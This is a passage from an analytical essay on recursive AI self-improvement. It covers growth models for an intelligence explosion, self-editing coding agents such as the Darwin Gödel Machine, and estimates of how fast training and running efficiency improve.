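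Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into separate links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another, and multiply the links to get the strength of the loop. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI makes research 0.8% faster, the loop has a strength of 0.4. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is 1 − β in the growth law. If β is 0.5, the total is 0.9, just below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Raising the link from algorithms to capability from 0.5 to 0.7 brings the total to 1.06. Because the links are multiplied, one weak link weakens the whole loop, however strong the other is. The elasticities may change as AI improves, so a laboratory that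 passes the threshold may later fall below it.

The neat division at r = 1 partly reflects the choice of equation. Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential and still never reach infinity at a finite date. One example is dA/dt = A·log(A), whose solution is an exponential with an exponent that itself grows exponentially. He suggests that this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the discoveries of the others. If such equations are possible, researchers cannot tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth would reach infinity at a finite date, because that depends on returns at levels that AI has not yet reached.

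### How long an improvement takes to return

The growth law also assumes that every gain, however small, takes effect immediately. In practice, a better training method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it. Suppose that in the three-job example, the doubling of speed from A starts six months after the laboratory finishes A. The order B, A, C is still best, but it now takes 21 months instead of 18.

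Ord builds this delay into his model by letting capability rise in steps, one for each turn of the feedback loop. If the generation time is fixed, capability can never reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose each turn adds A² to capability A. With continuous growth, this rule would take capability to infinity at a finite date. In steps, starting from 2, A becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. The numbers soon become enormous, but each is finite, and only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period.

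Infinite growth by a finite date requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total time is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the paradox of the runner who has to cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances. If the turns take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit. If turn n takes 1/n^1.01 years, only slightly less, all the turns together take about 100 years. Ord's other requirement, the boundlessness condition, is that the gains must add up to more than any limit. His theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both conditions hold.

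Whether capability, A, reaches infinity at a finite date depends much less on the size of the gains than one might expect. In one of Ord's examples, A is multiplied by 2^A at every turn, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date because the turns shorten only as 1/n. In another, turn n adds only 1/n to A, but A does reach infinity at a finite date because the turns shorten as 1/n^1.01. A shrinking doubling time doesn't guarantee this outcome either. In the sequence that starts with 2, A doubles ever more often but stays finite at every date, because every turn takes equally long.

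A delay also limits growth that never comes close to infinity. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) takes a small gain in research ability and calculates the ratio of how much it adds to later research to how quickly research gets harder. He counts only the part of the gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The ratio is a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease. A small gain grows with each cycle of improvement if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

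More money, staff or chips make research faster, but in Burtsev's basic model they do not change the reproduction number, which limits how much a gain can multiply in each turn of the loop. If the number is 1.5 and a turn takes six months, a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however fast the research is. If a turn takes one month, the limit is about 130-fold. Shortening the loop can therefore help more than adding researchers.

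In Burtsev's model, this kind of growth also can't continue indefinitely within one research approach, because he assumes that the work gets harder as capability nears the approach's limit. With his reference settings, the difficulty term is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at four-fifths of the way. If the feedback has a constant strength of 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 at three-fifths of the way. A new approach could prolong the growth by raising the limit.

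Gains can also pass between laboratories. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each picks up gains from the other at a strength of 0.4. Neither can sustain growth on its own, because 0.7 is below 1, but the pair can, because their combined number is 1.1. Studying only one laboratory could therefore give the wrong answer about whether growth is sustained across the field.

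### Solomonoff's series

Solomonoff's 1985 paper already described an intelligence explosion in which each improvement shortened the wait for the next. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Once artificial computer scientists matched the total capacity of human ones, the halving time would drop to two years, and adding more of them would shorten it further.

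In Solomonoff's equations, the size of the research community reaches infinity at a finite date for any level of spending. If a project spends enough each year to buy, at the starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the growth soon depends mostly on itself. Solomonoff did not take the result literally. He said that "infinity is a bit high" and that such results usually mean an equation has stopped being valid, but he thought a hundredfold increase in 11 years very likely.

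Ord gives a simpler version in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. AI researchers running on the new chips then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so speed has increased 16-fold after three years and nine months, and an observer could not yet tell whether the limit existed. Without the limit, speed reaches a thousand times its starting level about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and a million times about two minutes before. With it, speed has increased 32-fold by the end of the fourth year and then grows 16-fold each year, passing a thousandfold five and a quarter years from the start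 and a millionfold after seven and three-quarters.

With the floor, growth is no longer infinite, but it is still extraordinarily fast. A stronger objection is that something other than the researchers' speed may limit progress in chips. Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines Intel's engineers suddenly getting computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky guessed that chips would then double in power about every 17 months instead of every 18, because computing was not the engineers' limiting resource. Solomonoff's researchers are themselves computers, so faster chips speed up all of their thinking, not just their calculations. But they still have to wait for new chips to be made, and Ord adds that each doubling has needed more labour and capital than the last.

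### Loops of seconds, months and decades

Some feedback loops are much shorter than others. Ord estimates that an AI can try a better harness within seconds, whereas improving pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades.

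Under the rule for the three jobs, the harness is often the place to start, because even a small gain scores highly if it takes very little work. But Ord expects such gains to run out soon if the model stays the same, because the harness is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. If each gain is half the previous one, their total stays limited even when a turn takes only a second. Such a loop could meet the Zeno condition and still fail the boundlessness condition. Pretraining may have far more room for improvement, but each turn takes months.

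A laboratory could also try to speed up the slow loops directly. Ord discusses a case that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson raised in 2025, in which each AI makes its successor slightly quicker to train. If this could continue forever, training times might shrink fast enough for runaway growth, but Ord, like Eth and Davidson, expects training times to reach some minimum.

Ord derives a likely sequence of phases from this. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

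Suppose each turn of the loop improves capability by 10%. With one turn a year, capability grows by 10% a year. If AI shortens each turn to a week, and no further, capability grows about 140-fold a year for as long as the gains last. The growth rate rises only during the change from yearly to weekly turns, so models of accelerating growth fit that period best and would overestimate growth after it.

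The ceiling might come from the hardware, the type of algorithm or the available training data, so an explosion could end well below the greatest possible intelligence. Ord recommends that leading laboratories report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. He also warns that growth can be dangerous without accelerating. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

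### How the choice of measure bends the curve

All of these curves depend on how researchers measure capability, and chess shows why this is a problem. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs in Elo points, the usual rating for players. Their ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. The post uses this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

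Ord argues that the line is straight partly because of the scale. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning. A player with a 100-point advantage should win about 64% of the time, which is odds of 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A program that gains Elo points at a steady rate therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Both descriptions fit the same games, and the data don't show which scale is right for intelligence.

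The choice of scale affects some conclusions more than others. A quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm grows slower than exponentially. But if the quantity reaches infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, so the threshold for that kind of growth is the same on both scales. This holds only when each measure can rise without limit whenever the other does.

Many measures of AI do not satisfy that requirement. An AI that makes one mistake in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that makes one in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. If mistakes disappear, the average number of tasks between them becomes infinite, but reliability only reaches 100%. Ord sees the same problem in the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long they take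 a skilled person. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of that kind, but it might still be slow to learn or lack originality. The course notes *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement* suggest a similar measure based on task length, which becomes infinite at a finite date on their most worrying growth curve. By Ord's reasoning, an AI could reach that point and still not be superintelligent.

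Efficiency, the quantity in the growth law, has the same weakness. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Even with unlimited efficiency, an AI might stop improving at work that a program can't check.

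## Surrounding software and running cost

Most self-improvement that researchers have tried with language models starts with the harness, the software around the model, because changing it requires no retraining. A researcher who only rents access to a model can still change all of this software, and can restore the old file if an edit does harm.

Tests are also cheap. In the best-known experiment, trying out a new harness on 60 programming tasks cost about $350, far less than training a large model. Running efficiency has the further advantage that nobody has to judge whether a change was a good idea. A faster version of a program only has to give the same answers as the old one, and a computer can check the answers and time the run.

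### Programs that edit themselves

The theoretical model for these experiments is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so later programs test their changes instead.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, describes an early version built on a language model. It starts with an "improver", a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks the language model for better versions, and returns the best. The improver is itself a program, so it can work on its own code:

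I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, which never changes, and û is the score. The score measures how much an improver raises the quality of solutions to other tasks, so STOP selects directly for skill at improving. It selects for performance in only one round, in the hope that this will carry over to many. Later improvers did better than the first with GPT-4 as the language model but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a system needs a certain level of ability before it can work on its own machinery.

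### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent, which is a language model with a harness that lets it read, write and run code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has four steps.

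The program keeps an archive of every working agent so far and begins by choosing a parent from it. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Its weight is s/(1 + n), where n is the number of working children and s is an S-shaped function of the score. For an agent that solves 50% of its tasks, s is 0.5, and for one that solves 20%, s is about 0.047. A 50% agent with nine working children therefore has about the same chance as a 20% agent with none. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance, so the program can return to an old design that looked unpromising.

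Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure by reading the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child. DGM then tests the child on 10 programming tasks. It tests children that can still edit code on more tasks, and the strongest on as many as 200. It excludes children from the archive if they fail to run or can no longer edit code.

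Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The best agents had learned to view a file by line and replace single passages of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

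### How much of the gain came from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues ran versions of DGM with one part removed or changed to test whether a rising score came from better editing by the agents or just from a long search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
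| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, so that editing ability could not improve, DGM's score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full program. More than half of DGM's gain can therefore be explained without self-improvement. The remaining 11 and 10 points might come from agents that had become better at editing, though 10 points on Polyglot is only five tasks. The comparison also doesn't control for spending, since the full program cost about $22,000 and the version with a fixed editor about $10,000.

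There is some direct evidence that the agents got better at editing. In the full program, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, against 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. But the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents did edit themselves. In that version, one bad edit damages the agent that has to make the next one.

DGM depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this and found that an agent's own score predicted its descendants' success poorly. Their program therefore scores an agent by the share of tests that it and its descendants pass. Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 20 each, while agent B passes 24 and its children pass 33 and 36. A does better than B on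 its own, but A and its children pass 39% of their tests and B and its children pass 52%, so the program would tend to develop B further.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified tasks with GPT-5 mini. It scored higher and used less processor time than DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a 2025 program that edits its entire codebase. SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The result shows that a search aimed at productive families works better than one aimed at high scores. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the new search rule, so the gain in search efficiency came from humans.

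### A test of getting better at improving

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the ability to improve separately from the ability to do the task. In DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into a request for the next edit, and agents could not change it. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. The researchers had hyperagents practise on two jobs, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then gave the hyperagents a job they had never seen, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

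For this test, the researchers froze the part of each hyperagent that makes improvements and let it produce up to 50 new grading agents. They recorded how far the best one surpassed the starting agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. An improver without practice gained 0, and so did improvers from DGM runs that people had adapted by hand to the two practice jobs. The practised hyperagents gained 0.63. Transferring only the improving part gave 0.62, while transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.10. The hyperagents had written a tracker for test results and a memory of what had worked, both of which were useful on the new job.

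This is much better evidence than a rising coding score that a system is getting better at making improvements, but the size of the gain is misleading. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the 0.63 came from fixing the format. When Zhang and colleagues ran the complete system for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier practice reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The practice saved time but did not clearly improve the final result. The researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The model, the tests and the main rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

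Other successors have mostly changed the search. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combines ideas from different branches of the family tree, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while it works on a task, so a generation can be shorter than a single task.

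The reported scores keep rising, but they are weak evidence about which search is best. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a rise from 17% to 53% for SICA, and 78.3% for a 2026 successor on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The experiments used different tasks, and the successor ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that DGM used. A better model may explain much of the difference in scores.

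In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, in which a coding agent works on the code that trains a small language model. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent improved a different model from the one it ran on, so it did not become better at research. For the improvement to be recursive, someone would have to use such changes to train the next agent.

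### Faster code for the same work

Google has used a loop of this kind to speed up the training of its own models. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and builds on the best. It was applied to a kernel, a small routine that chips run over and over, for multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also achieved a 32.5% speedup in a kernel for attention, the operation a model uses to relate parts of a text to one another.

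The 23% kernel speedup cut total training time by only 1% because the kernel was a small part of training. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own time. If that amounts to 1% of all training time, the kernel took up only about 5%, and even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. On a three-month training run, the 1% saves about a day. The engineering time saved may matter more, since Google DeepMind reported that work on such kernels went from months of effort to days of automated experiments.

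Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger numbers from a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

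Anthropic changed the model but kept the task, the goal and the correctness checks the same. It does not report whether each model had the same time and computing power. Because people had fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance, the test also does not cover choosing what to work on.

A 52-fold gain was possible only because the starting code ran at less than 2% of its achievable speed. Code that already runs at a quarter of its achievable speed can become at most 4 times as fast. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up and recommends comparing the models with each other and with a person.

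The test is good evidence that Claude became much better at one kind of research work within a year. It does not show a closed loop, because speeding up the small test program did not help to produce Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues also say that AI might advance rapidly at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, in which case the slower kinds would hold back the loop.

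### More copies or faster thought

A laboratory that needs less computing power for each answer can use the spare capacity to run more copies of a model or, with some kinds of savings, to make each copy think faster. Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks, each depending on the result of the one before, and an AI takes a day for each task. With ten times as many copies, the laboratory can finish ten such projects in ten days, but each still takes ten days. A single copy that thinks ten times as fast also finishes ten projects in ten days, but the first is ready after one day and the second can build on it. Faster thinking therefore shortens the time each generation takes, whereas extra copies only allow more projects to run in parallel within a generation.

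The growth law from the previous section shows the same difference between running more copies and running faster ones. With a λ of 0.5, ten times as many copies make research only 3.2 times as fast, because copies repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. If every copy thinks ten times as fast, the same team does the same work in a tenth of the time, provided its experiments speed up too.

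Some improvements let more copies of a model run at once without making each copy faster. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. A chip can work on many answers at once, which raises its total output, but each answer may then take longer. A smaller model of equal ability allows more copies and also makes each one faster, because it needs less computation for each piece.

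*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that extra copies are no substitute for ability, much as Hall argues about speed. Tadepalli notes that the standard growth law treats researchers as interchangeable. It therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. He defines efficiency as research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, so in his model, running AI on less compute is like adding automated researchers with the same skills.

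Making models cheaper to run also speeds up work on harnesses, since most of the money in a search like DGM's goes to running models. However, a harness can improve an agent's score while making it less efficient to run. An agent that makes several attempts at each task and keeps the best may solve more tasks, but it also uses several times as much computing power. If three attempts raise the share of solved tasks from 40% to 50%, each solved task takes 2.4 times as much computing power.

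### How fast running costs fall

Estimates of how quickly running costs fall vary widely. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the prices of models with equal benchmark scores. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and performance level, with a median of 50. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for leading models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of about 3 a year.

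The last figure comes closest to measuring running efficiency. A price can fall because a company accepts a smaller profit or because chips get cheaper, and neither lets a laboratory run more copies on the chips it already owns. Comparing models with equal benchmark scores may also overstate progress if developers trained small models for the benchmark and those models do worse on real research.

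According to Tadepalli, existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by about an order of magnitude. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, a search that costs $22,000 today would cost about $2,400 in two years. If it improves by a factor of 30 each year, the same search would cost about $24.

To find out whether gains in running efficiency can sustain themselves, Tadepalli estimates the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. His best estimate is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In his simulations, a software-driven intelligence explosion occurred in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The outcome also depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do more kinds of research, but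 the rate of efficiency progress contributed more uncertainty than all his other inputs combined, so better measurements inside AI companies would be unusually valuable.

### Where the gains run out

Kernels have the clearest limit on improvement. A chip can do only so many operations per second, so a kernel that already runs at 50% of the maximum can at most double in speed, and one at 80% can get at most 25% faster. Even an AI that is a thousand times better at writing kernels cannot exceed that maximum, and each speedup leaves less room for the next.

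Running efficiency as a whole can improve more than kernel speed can, because a laboratory can also reduce the calculation that each answer requires. It can train a small model to imitate a large one, or design a network that uses only some of its parts for each word. These methods aren't bound by the limit on kernel speed, but they usually require new training, which takes longer and costs more. So the quickest ways to reduce a model's running cost tend to have the smallest possible savings.

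The limit on what can be gained by improving a harness is harder to calculate. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a formal argument that applies to DGM. If the model and the other outside resources stay fixed, an ordinary program with the same access could simulate the entire process, including every change the agents make to themselves. Self-editing therefore doesn't let the system solve any class of problem that was out of reach in principle. The argument doesn't limit how much faster or more reliable the system might become, so the practical limit has to be found by experiment.

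The experiments suggest that improvements to the surrounding software often soon reach their limit. When the starting agent made every edit in DGM, progress came early and then tapered off. The full program did better, but its best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by people and fell short of the best private ones. Much of its gain came from fixing obvious weaknesses, such as an editing tool that had to replace a whole file to change one line.

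A harness that helps one model may also do little for another. DGM's Polyglot run used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks, and its score on the full benchmark more than doubled. When Zhang and colleagues ran other models in the resulting harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Gains of about one point suggest that most of the changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share, though Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that the improvements generalise.

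The SWE-bench run shows the opposite pattern. In the simple starting harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the score from 20% to 19%. In the evolved harness, the same replacement raised it from 50% to 59.5%. The newer model's advantage appeared only in the evolved harness, which raised its score more than the older model's. A harness that has stopped improving may therefore start to improve again with a better model, but a laboratory has to train that model first.

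## Learning speed and memory

Laboratories get better models by training them, so any self-improvement loop that needs a new model can go only as fast as models learn. This limit is the main reason to improve learning first. A faster kernel speeds up one calculation, and a better harness may suit only one model, but a better way to learn helps with every skill the system acquires afterwards, including research and the design of learning methods.

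Suppose an AI needs ten skills for some kind of research and learns them one after another, each in 10 weeks, for a total of 100 weeks. Suppose 20 weeks of work would halve the time every later skill takes. If the laboratory does that work first, the AI has all ten skills after 70 weeks. If the laboratory waits until the AI has five of them, the total is 95 weeks. But if the AI has to do the work itself and needs the first five skills to do it, 95 weeks is the shortest possible total. Faster learning may therefore be the most valuable improvement to make early, but the AI may need other skills before it can make it.

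### Three ways to learn efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC puzzles to test how well a system learns from a few examples. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given what its designers built in, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two programs play chess equally well, the one that needed fewer practice games and less built-in chess knowledge is more intelligent. Developers can make a system more skilled by training it on more data, so an AI might match human researchers at today's research and still be much less intelligent than they are.

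Efficient learning can mean three things for a language model. Training efficiency reduces the computing power needed for training, and sample efficiency reduces the data needed. Learning during use happens after the initial training, either from the text in the model's context or through further changes to its weights.

An improvement in one kind of learning efficiency can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A model that spends a long time writing practice problems based on a few human examples learns more from each example but uses more computing power. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, does the reverse. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability for about 3% of the training compute. But the larger model has to exist already, so imitation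 alone does not produce a model better than the best one available.

People are furthest ahead of AI models in sample efficiency. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 210 million words by the age of 18. Developers train leading models on at least tens of thousands of times as many. The comparison is not quite fair, because evolution shaped the brain before a person hears any words. But an experienced programmer can learn a new programming language from one book, and programming languages are too recent for the brain to have evolved to learn them.

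### How fast training efficiency improves

Most measurements concern training efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in pretraining halved about every eight months. Two other estimates cover the whole of training. One is from a study of METR's time horizons by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and the other is a best guess in Ho's essay for Epoch AI.

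Other estimates are much higher or lower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks which model has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reran public training methods from successive years on a small scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested particular inventions in small networks and extrapolated to large ones. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a separate figure for progress with data and model size held fixed.

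| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | All training |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | All training |
| MIRI | about 60× | Cheapest model to reach each level |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Pretraining at the largest scales, 2012–2023 |
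| Gundlach | 1.6× | Fixed data and model size |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 |

Part of the disagreement comes from poor data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track a long trend. Some estimates are based on a line fitted to a handful of models, and Ho mentions one that implies a gain of 30,000× a year. He also criticises his own 2024 estimate for assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption the growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

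Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known figures near 3× a year refer to different quantities, some to training and one to running a finished model. MIRI's 60× describes how quickly others can cheaply match an ability someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

Ho finds his own best guess of 10× a year hard to explain. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies that training became about a million times as efficient between them. Their algorithms don't look different enough for that. He thinks better data accounts for much of the gap.

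Patel and Han tested whether gains from better data and better training recipes multiply. They combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public collection of text and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains would total 44×, but the measured joint gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap, with a combined gain of 7.9× when the separate gains multiply to 21.7×. Turchin and Denkenberger's billionfold estimate assumed that gains from about thirty sources multiply in full, but the gains in both of these experiments fell well short of that.

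### When small tests mislead

Gundlach and colleagues compare two training methods by a factor f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. If f is the same at every scale, a test on a small model shows what fraction of compute the new method will save on a large one. If f grows with C, the test underestimates that saving.

Most of the changes they tested behaved in the first way, and most saved less than a factor of 2 each. The switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which present language models use, behaved in the second way. It saved a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and a factor of 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives a factor of 352.

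They estimate that training at that scale became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose effect did not depend on scale together contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year. The largest Transformer they trained had only 29 million weights, so the estimate relies on extrapolation. Ho notes that this extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute, and he would like to see the experiment repeated on larger models.

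Human researchers have already drawn wrong conclusions from small experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with growing compute to put most of it into larger models and comparatively little into more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work attributed the 2020 result partly to the small size of the models tested. The two approaches are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's team tested, but they diverge at larger scales.

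An AI that searches for learning methods would have the same difficulty. Suppose method X doubles training efficiency at every scale. Method Y multiplies it by only 1.2 in a small test, but that factor triples with every hundredfold increase in compute. X looks better in the test, but with 10,000 times the compute, Y multiplies efficiency by almost 11 and X still only doubles it. To find Y, the AI has to run tests at several scales and extrapolate the trend, which takes longer and uses more chips. A program like Karpathy's *autoresearch*, which judges each change by a five-minute run, is well suited to finding changes like X, which have mattered least if Gundlach and colleagues are right.

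Improving training data may be easier to automate. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with the observation that many past improvements in data are the kind an automated researcher could find by training models on different selections and comparing the results. But most of the collections they tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, so the supply of such gains is finite. They also suspect that strict selection helps small models more than large ones, which have room for lower-quality text.

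Scale also affects how much of the past rate of progress would carry over to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so an invention like the Transformer, which saves more compute at larger scales, saved more each year without further discovery. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that progress would be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve the returns to research, r, so an r of 1.2 would become 0.6 and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

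### Learning methods that machines found

Researchers have started to automate the design of learning methods. Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). People normally write the rule that determines how an agent changes after each experience, but here a second neural network replaced the hand-written rule. It used what an agent had done and what followed to set targets for the agent's actions and predictions, and the agent was then adjusted towards those targets. Some of the predictions had no meaning fixed in advance, so the network could define new quantities for agents to predict.

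The researchers ran many agents on 57 Atari games and repeatedly adjusted the second network so that the agents it taught earned more reward. The resulting rule, Disco57, outperformed existing human-designed rules on those games. It also did well on games not used to discover it, and a version discovered on 103 environments did better still. The search used little compute by the standards of the field. The best rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, which Oh and colleagues equate with about three ordinary experiments.

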